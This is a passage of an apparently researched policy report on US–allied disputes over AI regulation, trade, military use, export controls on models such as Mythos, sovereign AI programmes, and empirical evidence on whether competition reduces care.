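The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the following June the European Parliament and the member states approved one. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (Şeker, *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*, 2026). The delay affects uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing borrowers (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI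 Act to 2027*, 2025).

Competition was one reason for the EU's proposal to delay its high-risk AI rules to 2027. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* calls simpler rules "key" to long-term competitiveness, and To Vima's *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* reports that the proposal followed complaints from large technology firms. A Commission official replied that "simplification is not deregulation". The technical standards explaining how companies should comply were also not ready.

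Changes to the delay during negotiations suggest that missing standards were not the only reason for it. Under the Commission's first proposal, the duties for uses such as recruitment would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or in December 2027 at the latest. *AI Act changes*, by the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes this version and mentions intense lobbying for a delay. The final law set fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. But lawmakers may have chosen fixed dates because they are easier to plan around, which has little to do with rivals.

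The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. It banned AI apps that create nude images of real people without their consent, and it cut a proposed grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the law keeps its main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gave the EU more time. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry thinks deregulation is moving too slowly, while digital-rights groups think it has gone too far.

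The episode is fairly good evidence that fear of falling behind can postpone protections for people applying for jobs and loans. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because the delay did not affect the EU's separate duties for developers of the most capable general models, which began in August 2025.

### Privacy, online speech and the American companies

Two older European laws have caused more friction than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and requires the largest ones to reduce the risks they create. Vance criticised both in Paris, saying that the GDPR burdens small firms with endless legal costs and that protecting children online is very different from stopping adults from reading opinions that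 a government considers misinformation.

The privacy dispute passes the test. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that more than 5,000 companies used to send data to the United States, because American intelligence agencies could access the data and Europeans had too little legal protection. European companies also depended on those transfers, and many faced new legal costs after the ruling. The American government conducted the surveillance to find terrorists and foreign spies. The two sides eventually negotiated stronger safeguards and a new agreement, which a lower EU court upheld in September 2025.

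American complaints about European speech laws also go beyond the interests of companies. Three days after the Paris summit, Vance told a security conference in Munich that free speech was in retreat in Europe. His examples included a British man convicted after praying silently near an abortion clinic, a case that involved no American platform. But the US government applied the principle unevenly, and in the following months it revoked the visas of foreign students over their political activism.

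In December 2025 the United States barred five Europeans from entering. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. Macron called the bans intimidation and an attack on Europe's digital sovereignty. European officials maintain that elected legislators passed the law and that it applies to any large platform operating in Europe.

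Earlier that month the Commission had fined the social network X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to its data. None of the charges concerned a particular opinion. X belongs to Elon Musk, whom CBS News described in early 2025 as a Trump ally, so political loyalty may be another reason for the American anger.

These laws increasingly apply to AI. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. The United States takes a broadly similar position on such images. A law Trump signed in May 2025 makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

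### Fines, taxes and tariffs

The largest threats of 2026 concerned money. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how a few very large companies, most of them American, treat businesses that rely on their services. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under this law. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) explains that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its app store.

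The next day Trump announced a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs on European goods. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the EU budget, a bigger contribution than many member states made. An expert Feng interviewed pointed out that tariffs would mostly hurt European exporters with no connection to technology.

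Trump had already threatened France over the 3 per cent tax it has charged since 2019 on some revenues of large digital companies. In June he spoke of a 100 per cent tariff on French wine. Later that month, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with him, he extended the threat to any country with such a tax (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, 25 American lawmakers also urged him to open trade investigations into EU technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

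The US objection to the EU's fine on Google is mostly about who enforces the rules and who collects the money, rather than about values. American officials accept much of the principle behind the fine, since the US government itself sued Google for abusing its dominance of online search. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that the company had broken the law. The EU also has a commercial interest, because its travel sites and app developers gain when Google has to treat them equally.

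The American offer to settle also looks like a bargain over money. In October, according to a POLITICO report quoted by the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026), the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Canada had accepted a similar bargain in June 2025, when it dropped its digital tax to restart trade talks with Washington. The Europeans seemed less willing. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that in late November some EU leaders were open to a confrontation with Trump over a digital tax and defence purchases.

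### Autonomous weapons

The argument over whether weapons should be allowed to choose and attack targets without a person's approval is older than the present AI boom. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on such weapons. At talks in Geneva about two weeks earlier, the United States, South Korea, Australia and Israel had opposed starting negotiations on a treaty, as had Russia. The talks worked by consensus, so a few countries could block treaty negotiations.

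Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, such as Austria, argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person, that nobody could be held responsible for its mistakes, and that cheap versions of these weapons would spread quickly. At a conference in Vienna in 2024, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". American diplomats had argued in 2018 that the laws of war already covered these weapons and that more accurate targeting could save civilian lives. Both sides invoked the protection of civilians, and much of their disagreement was about whether the weapons would work.

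France and Germany took a position in between, proposing to ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate the others. In 2021 every NATO member, including the United States, endorsed an AI strategy based on the broad principles that military AI should be lawful, reliable and subject to human responsibility.

Since 2023, governments have voted on autonomous weapons at the United Nations and signed statements at summits on responsible military AI, but none of the texts is binding.

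| Date | Text | Support | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | Yes | Yes |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | 61 countries | Yes | Yes |
| November 2025 | UN committee vote on a further resolution | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | No | Yes |
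| February 2026 | Principles for military AI, A Coruña in Spain | 35 of 85 countries present | No | Yes |

Britain sometimes took the less restrictive side. At the Paris summit in 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a separate statement calling for limits on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in war, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. China signed in The Hague but not in Seoul or A Coruña.

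Arms makers' profits do not explain the American change of position very well. The United States had a huge arms industry both when it voted for the UN resolution in 2023 and when it voted against the later one in 2025. Its government changed between the votes, and the new one distrusted international rules more and had a stronger fear of moving too slowly. Countries with large armies have more to lose from limits than Austria does, but that is an interest in military power, which the test does not rule out. European governments also protected their own armies by exempting military uses from the AI Act.

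In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their adversaries do not. If he is right, many countries that refuse to sign share the values of those that do, and some might sign an agreement that also bound Russia and China.

So far these differences have not stopped the allies from sharing military AI. NATO bought a version of the American Maven system in 2025, a few weeks after the quarrel in Paris. European commanders apparently cared more about getting a working system quickly than about whether the country supplying it agreed with them on rules.

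### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Military AI also divides people within one country. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

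Anthropic's dispute was much more serious because the government tried to punish the company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. When the two negotiated how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not operate fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

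The company gave a different kind of reason for each limit. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a position it could change as the technology improves. It objected to domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology would make worse.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military operates, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about how to use AI than about who had the authority to decide. Anthropic could reply that a government with no plans to do something loses little by promising not to do it, and the Pentagon could answer that a future emergency might change its plans.

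The talks collapsed at the end of February 2026. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hours later, Axios reports, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and that its agreement contained similar limits. The agreement allowed use for lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy to prevent abuses. Critics thought this left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Within days OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

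If the two companies had insisted on the same written limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace either of them. OpenAI gave up much of that leverage by signing first and strengthening the terms afterwards. But if the leading suppliers had jointly refused, private companies would have been dictating military policy to an elected government, and they might also have broken competition law.

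Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

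In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important operations fail. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The rulings give the company a partial victory, but it is still shut out of military work.

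By the test, Anthropic's position was mainly about values. The company says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation shortly before its share sale. Opposing the Pentagon won it customers, but it had little reason to expect that they would make up for the loss. The government would have reason to want control of its own weapons even if no company profited from it.

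Some allied governments fear American technology in general for much the same reason the Pentagon fears Claude. Each worries that a supplier with different values could restrict a system it relies on. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours, whereas a European government that wanted to replace its American suppliers would have far fewer alternatives.

### Whether these quarrels speed up the race

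Value disputes can also slow AI down. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. The next year Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. These decisions delayed Europeans' access to AI, but there is little sign that they slowed training in the United States. American developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars despite Europe's rules, though in principle a company that loses part of a large market has less money for its next model.

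The disputes also do not seem to have made the leading developers go faster. The developers were already racing one another and China, and no European company was close enough to OpenAI or Anthropic to threaten them. The disputes are more likely to increase the number of competitors, because distrust gives allied governments a reason to pay for their own AI. Those governments also hope for jobs, tax revenue and influence, so values are only one of their motives.

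The damage to common rules is easier to see, but it is also limited. Britain continued its technical work with the United States after refusing to sign in Paris, and the two governments' AI institutes jointly tested a Chinese model in July 2026. Engineers can agree on whether a model helps with cyberattacks even if their ministers disagree about diversity or free speech. Binding limits on surveillance or weapons would require the allies to agree on what AI is for, and they have moved further apart on that question since 2023.

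The disputes over digital taxes and the Digital Markets Act, which account for many of the most prominent threats, are mostly commercial. Commercial interests explain the disputes over privacy, weapons and Anthropic less well. Governments can settle a commercial dispute by trading concessions, as Canada did, but a European court that considers American surveillance a violation of basic rights cannot change its ruling in exchange for better trade terms.

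## Allied countries that build their own AI, 2022 to 2026

Sovereign AI is AI capacity, such as chips, data centres and models, that a country controls itself to avoid depending on others. Since 2022 many American allies have put public money into it, even though the United States is their main supplier of AI and has promised to defend most of them. The British investor Ian Hogarth predicted something like this in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* and questioned whether Britain would have done better if DeepMind had stayed independent.

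How easily a supplier can cut a country off from AI depends on what the country buys. Chips that have already arrived keep working if the supplier stops selling, though they fall behind newer ones within a few years. Cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, can be cut off in minutes, as can a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a customer has downloaded it. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own American chips is therefore much safer from a cutoff than one that rents everything. Europe mostly rents, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of its cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research.

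Fear of a cut-off can lead to spending quite quickly. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom Trump had placed under sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but later that year the court decided to move to German office software. The same fear has led governments to pay for alternatives in AI, at far greater cost.

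### Pressure over chip-making machines

The American chip controls of October 2022 would have achieved much less if China could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines. After American lobbying, the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The US government now wanted limits on the previous generation too. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that her country would not simply copy the American rules. But in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both agreed to tighten their own export controls. Japan's controls, on 23 kinds of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch ones followed in September.

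The United States then went further than the Dutch. In October 2023 it extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that the Dutch had left out. Bloomberg reported that American officials also got ASML to cancel some shipments weeks before the Dutch restrictions on them were due to begin. In 2024 American officials considered claiming authority over foreign machines that contained even a trace of American technology. They did so in December but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls.

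The Dutch and Japanese governments had a lot to lose. China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up. Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that China might retaliate by withholding minerals that carmakers need. Both governments agreed partly because of American pressure and partly because they worried about China's army. They had also learned that Washington was prepared to make the decision for them.

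### A ranking of friends

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries faced a limit, including 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, was among them, as were Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states.

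A middle-group country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H200s through the end of 2027. It could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and small orders did not count toward it. Fifty thousand chips would have been plenty for a model like DeepSeek's R1, but not enough to keep up with the leading American companies. Biden's officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China and to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and a few trusted countries. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

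The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and began negotiating with countries one at a time. Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and according to Reuters, a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That was ten times what the rule's basic limit would have allowed Poland, a treaty ally, over nearly three years. The limits were gone, but allies now knew that an American government had been willing to rank them and that their rank could depend on the next deal.

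### Selling the whole American package

Trump's officials also wanted allies to buy more American AI. An executive order in July 2025 created a programme to export it in complete packages that include chips, data, models, security and applications. According to CyberScoop, the programme's aims include spreading American standards and governance models and securing "continued technological dominance".

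*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, explains the programme's terms. In principle, at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware must be American-made, and the models must come from companies that Americans own and control. Suppliers may not use Chinese open-weight models. An allied company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only if the Commerce Department exempts it as a "national champion", and then only in its home country, so the programme gives allied developers little room to compete abroad. With this exemption, France's Mistral could supply the models for a package sold in France, but not for one sold in Germany.

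The International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme for the Commerce Department, received 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose the first 33 on 16 November. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the programme's name.) Deals for the chosen packages get faster export reviews and help getting federal finance.

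GPPi suspects the programme is partly a hurried reply to the popularity of Chinese models, without much of a plan, and partly a tool of trade policy, which Washington could use to make scarce chips conditional on buying American products at every other layer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, raise the more mundane possibility that the government will end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

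The department published its new chip rule on the day it named the 33 packages. Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). GPPi had named Indonesia and Brazil among the likely targets of the export programme. The two policies may be less contradictory than they look, since a faster licence is worth more to a buyer who needs one. But needing a licence also gives that buyer more reason to fear dependence.

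### Who got to use Mythos

In 2026 the worry spread from chips to models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to about 50 partners, through Project Glasswing. This let partners fix their software before attackers had a model as capable. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. According to The Decoder, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

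Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* describes the offer as being as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy.

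At the start of June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and several other countries, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*. The report also named NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the new partners provided infrastructure or widely used software, so a country on the list did not necessarily have a government agency that could use the model.

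Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the public had been using for three days. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to turn off both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

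Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Biden's ranking rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it never took effect. The G7 leaders met in France the following week but reached no agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving "trusted partners" access. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the technology should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

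The government let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*) and lifted the order on 30 June. Everyone could then use Fable again. Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA, which the press had listed as a partner in June, began testing it around September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA had not received and reportedly the British institute hadn't either. ENISA did have OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

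Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. He argues that American officials reacted hastily to a security scare with the only tool they had, and that they could coerce allies without shutting down some of their own most profitable companies. Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But American organisations regained access first while allies waited for months, which supports the Europeans. Losing access also does the same damage to a hospital that has built its systems around a model, whether the supplier's government is hostile or clumsy. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

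Trump's officials relaxed chip controls on China because they feared that cutting off customers would create a market for Huawei. Reiners's best point is that the same reasoning applies to allies, yet Washington has not guaranteed them access.

### Five programmes compared

These are the main commitments of four allies and one Gulf partner. The governments count money differently, and much of the computing capacity is still only planned.

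| | Money | Computing power | Leading domestic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and France | EU: €20 billion for "gigafactories", within a plan to raise €200 billion (2025). France: €109 billion, mostly private | JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips; each gigafactory would have about 100,000 | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), open-weight |
| Britain | About £2 billion of public money (2025) | Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips; public capacity is to grow twentyfold by 2030 | None near the frontier under British ownership |
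| South Korea | About 10 trillion won, or $7 billion, in the 2026 budget | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to government and industry (2025) | LG's K-EXAONE and SK Telecom's A.X K1 |
| Canada | C$2 billion (2024) | A planned public supercomputer and subsidies for renting chips | Cohere's Command A, which can run on two chips |
| UAE | State-backed funds, with no comparable public total | A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI and partners | Falcon and K2, both open-weight |

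Each country is funding a different kind of independence. Britain mainly wants computing power for its researchers and start-ups. Its strongest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. France has Europe's most capable domestic AI developer. Canada's Cohere sells models that businesses can run on their own machines. Japan has focused more on chips. In 2024 it promised over 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by 2030, including support for Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make the most advanced chips.

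South Korea has gone furthest in asking what counts as a domestic AI model. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models, aiming for 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign ones, with teams eliminated in regular rounds. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. But it still allowed all the teams to train on American chips. A Korean model without any Chinese or American parts would have been far harder to build, and probably much worse.

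According to *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), a Stanford University report found that "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give governments more control over where their data is stored and whose laws apply, but not over the underlying technology. This may be enough for a government worried about privacy, but it does little for one worried about an American export order.

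### Faster frontier, more followers or more customers

So far these programmes have mostly produced followers and customers. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, about one and a half times as many chips as DeepSeek had used a year earlier, while Mistral's American rivals were using far larger clusters. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than 300 times what the British government has promised. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself.

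A country far behind the leaders in AI does little to make them hurry. American companies can see the ranking fairly well, and in the version of the 2013 race model where teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the first two teams affects how they behave. A national AI model a year behind therefore has no effect. Followers that publish good open-weight models may even slightly reduce the pressure to race.

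Their spending has a larger effect. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice as much as the year before. This revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips, which the leading American developers will also use. In the short run it could slow those developers a little, since factories can make only so many chips and those bought for sovereign AI are not available to them. Over several years, as more factories are built, the extra demand probably speeds up progress at the frontier.

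The UAE is a clearer case of a sovereign programme directly supporting frontier AI developers. Its campus gives OpenAI land and electricity that are hard to find in the United States, and its state-backed fund MGX has invested in leading American AI companies. The programme may also bring these developers' most valuable models to more sites, each of which a foreign intelligence service could try to break into.

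Whether the spending makes sense for the countries themselves depends on what kind of cut-off they want to protect against. The order of June 2026 lasted 18 days. A government could get through a cut-off that short with a model six or twelve months behind the best, as long as it had the weights and enough chips to run them. Building a rival to Mythos would cost far more and would protect against a much longer cut-off, or one that came when having the best model would decide a conflict.

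Chinese models may be the cheapest fallback for allies. Reiners warns that Europeans may find models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible because they are inexpensive and perform well, and no foreign government can turn off a downloaded copy. An American policy meant to keep allies on American technology could therefore push some of them towards China, America's main rival.

### Coalitions, shared access and a CERN for AI

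Allies could instead try to make dependence safer, for example by joining a supply-chain coalition. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring friendly countries together on minerals, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. The EU joined in June 2026, after France held out for informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on equipment such as ASML's. Roberto Viola, the EU official who signed in Washington, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but, according to Reiners, did not get it.

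A coalition like this does not directly change the number of competitors in the race. It could build trust if each side depended on the other, since the United States needs ASML as much as Europe needs Nvidia. So far, members have promised to help secure American supplies without knowing what they can count on in return. Axios' *AI+ Government* concludes that allies will have to accept being trusted partners only in some cases. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who warned in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, now works on these questions at the State Department. He has dismissed Europe's wish for technological sovereignty as backward.

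Shared access would do more to reduce the number of separate programmes, because fewer governments would need to pay for their own models if they could rely on the best American ones. But they have little reason to rely on a promise that an official can revoke by letter. A useful agreement would have to limit the reasons for a cut-off and give customers time to prepare. It might also let an ally hold a copy of the model in a secure facility, though that would create another target for thieves. The European Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. The plan would help Europeans examine models, but it cannot oblige Washington to supply them.

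The most ambitious idea is a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. CERN let them build machines that none could afford alone. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which made sharing easy. Members of an AI laboratory would be sharing something with great commercial and military value, so they would have to agree on who could use it and for what. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European version would cost about €30–35 billion in its first three years, a small fraction of what one leading American company has committed.

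A joint laboratory reduces the number of competitors only if it replaces national projects. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Most European proposals would leave existing companies in place, so the laboratory would add another competitor.

In the example of five allied projects with an enmity of 0.4, the race model gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If three of them merged, the risk would fall to 17 per cent. If the allies instead kept all five and added a joint laboratory, it would rise to 58 per cent. A reliable access agreement that kept all five but lowered enmity to 0.25 would cut the risk to 20 per cent, nearly as much as the merger. These figures assume that every project has a real chance of winning, which most allied projects do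 not have today. A well-funded joint laboratory might have one, and France would then have to decide whether to give up an independent Mistral for it.

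## Experiments and data on competition and caution, 2002 to 2026

Every new allied AI programme adds a competitor, and in many of the race models an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. The evidence so far that people behave this way comes from history and from what insiders told reporters. OpenAI's testing times fell as its rivals caught up, but nobody knows how long the company would have tested the same models without rivals. To measure the effect of competition, researchers need to compare people who do similar work under different amounts of competition, or run a game whose rules they set.

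### Effort in patent races

Early experiments measured how hard people raced, not how careful they were. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model of a patent race and found only limited support for it. The model predicts that leaders invest more than followers, but they invested no more than followers who were not far behind. It also predicts that a leader who is far ahead races almost alone, which did not happen. Tied players did invest more near the finish, as predicted, but players in general invested more as they advanced, so the tie may have had little effect.

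A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, produced results closer to the theory. Players tried hardest when level, less when ahead and least when behind. A discouraged follower is harmless in races like these, but in the AI models the danger comes from a follower who can gamble instead of giving up. Neither experiment tested that choice.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that innovation among British firms, measured by their patents, first rose with competition and then fell. They argued that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape the competition, while firms far behind have less reason to catch up when competition is fierce, because their profits would be thin even if they caught up. More competition therefore does not always mean a faster race. But the patent data measure invention, and give little evidence of whether firms skipped precautions.

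### Biologists who fear being scooped

The best evidence on how competition affects care comes from biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, structural biologists grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a three-dimensional model to the results. The first team to publish gets most of the credit.

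Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this work through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which most journals require biologists to deposit their structures. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the result. Its software also checks every structure in the same way, so authors cannot overstate the quality of their own work. Hill and Stein combined three of these checks into one score that does not depend on whether the protein is interesting. The checks measure how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the team had set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible.

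Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team had been about rivals. Instead they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They called the prediction the protein's potential, and expected proteins with high potential to attract more teams. To check this, they counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited a near-identical protein by the time the first team's structure became public. About 10 per cent of high-potential proteins were in such a race, compared with about 6 per cent of low-potential ones. (High and low here mean the 90th and 10th percentiles.)

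Biologists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to roughly the bottom quarter. The speed result is less certain than the quality result because the records leave out the time teams spent growing crystals, which is often the slowest step.

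Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein allowed for protein size. Larger proteins are harder, and size predicts quality well, but allowing for it reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists were drawn to famous proteins. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

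Hill and Stein's strongest comparison uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many protein shapes as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other teams, so they had less to lose if somebody else published first. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's importance in these groups than in other teams. If important proteins were just harder to map, it should have fallen equally steeply in both. Attributing only the difference between the two kinds of team to competition, Hill and Stein estimate that it shortened high-potential projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

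The structural-genomics groups also tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins than other teams did. But their work was about as good as other teams' on unimportant proteins, and a gap in quality appeared only as the proteins' importance rose. A general difference in skill or equipment would not produce that pattern.

Another test compares human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Biologists finished work on them about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This evidence is weaker because biologists might also hurry with human proteins to help patients.

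Hill and Stein then ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. In half the scenarios, a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work, and in the rest there was almost certainly no rival. Biologists with a rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. Their score on a list of precautions, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 per cent lower. Some of the time saved might come from working longer hours or putting other projects aside, though people may be reluctant to admit they would skip a check. A survey of 8,237 scientists found that scientists in every field studied would speed up, and those in most fields would check less. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied.

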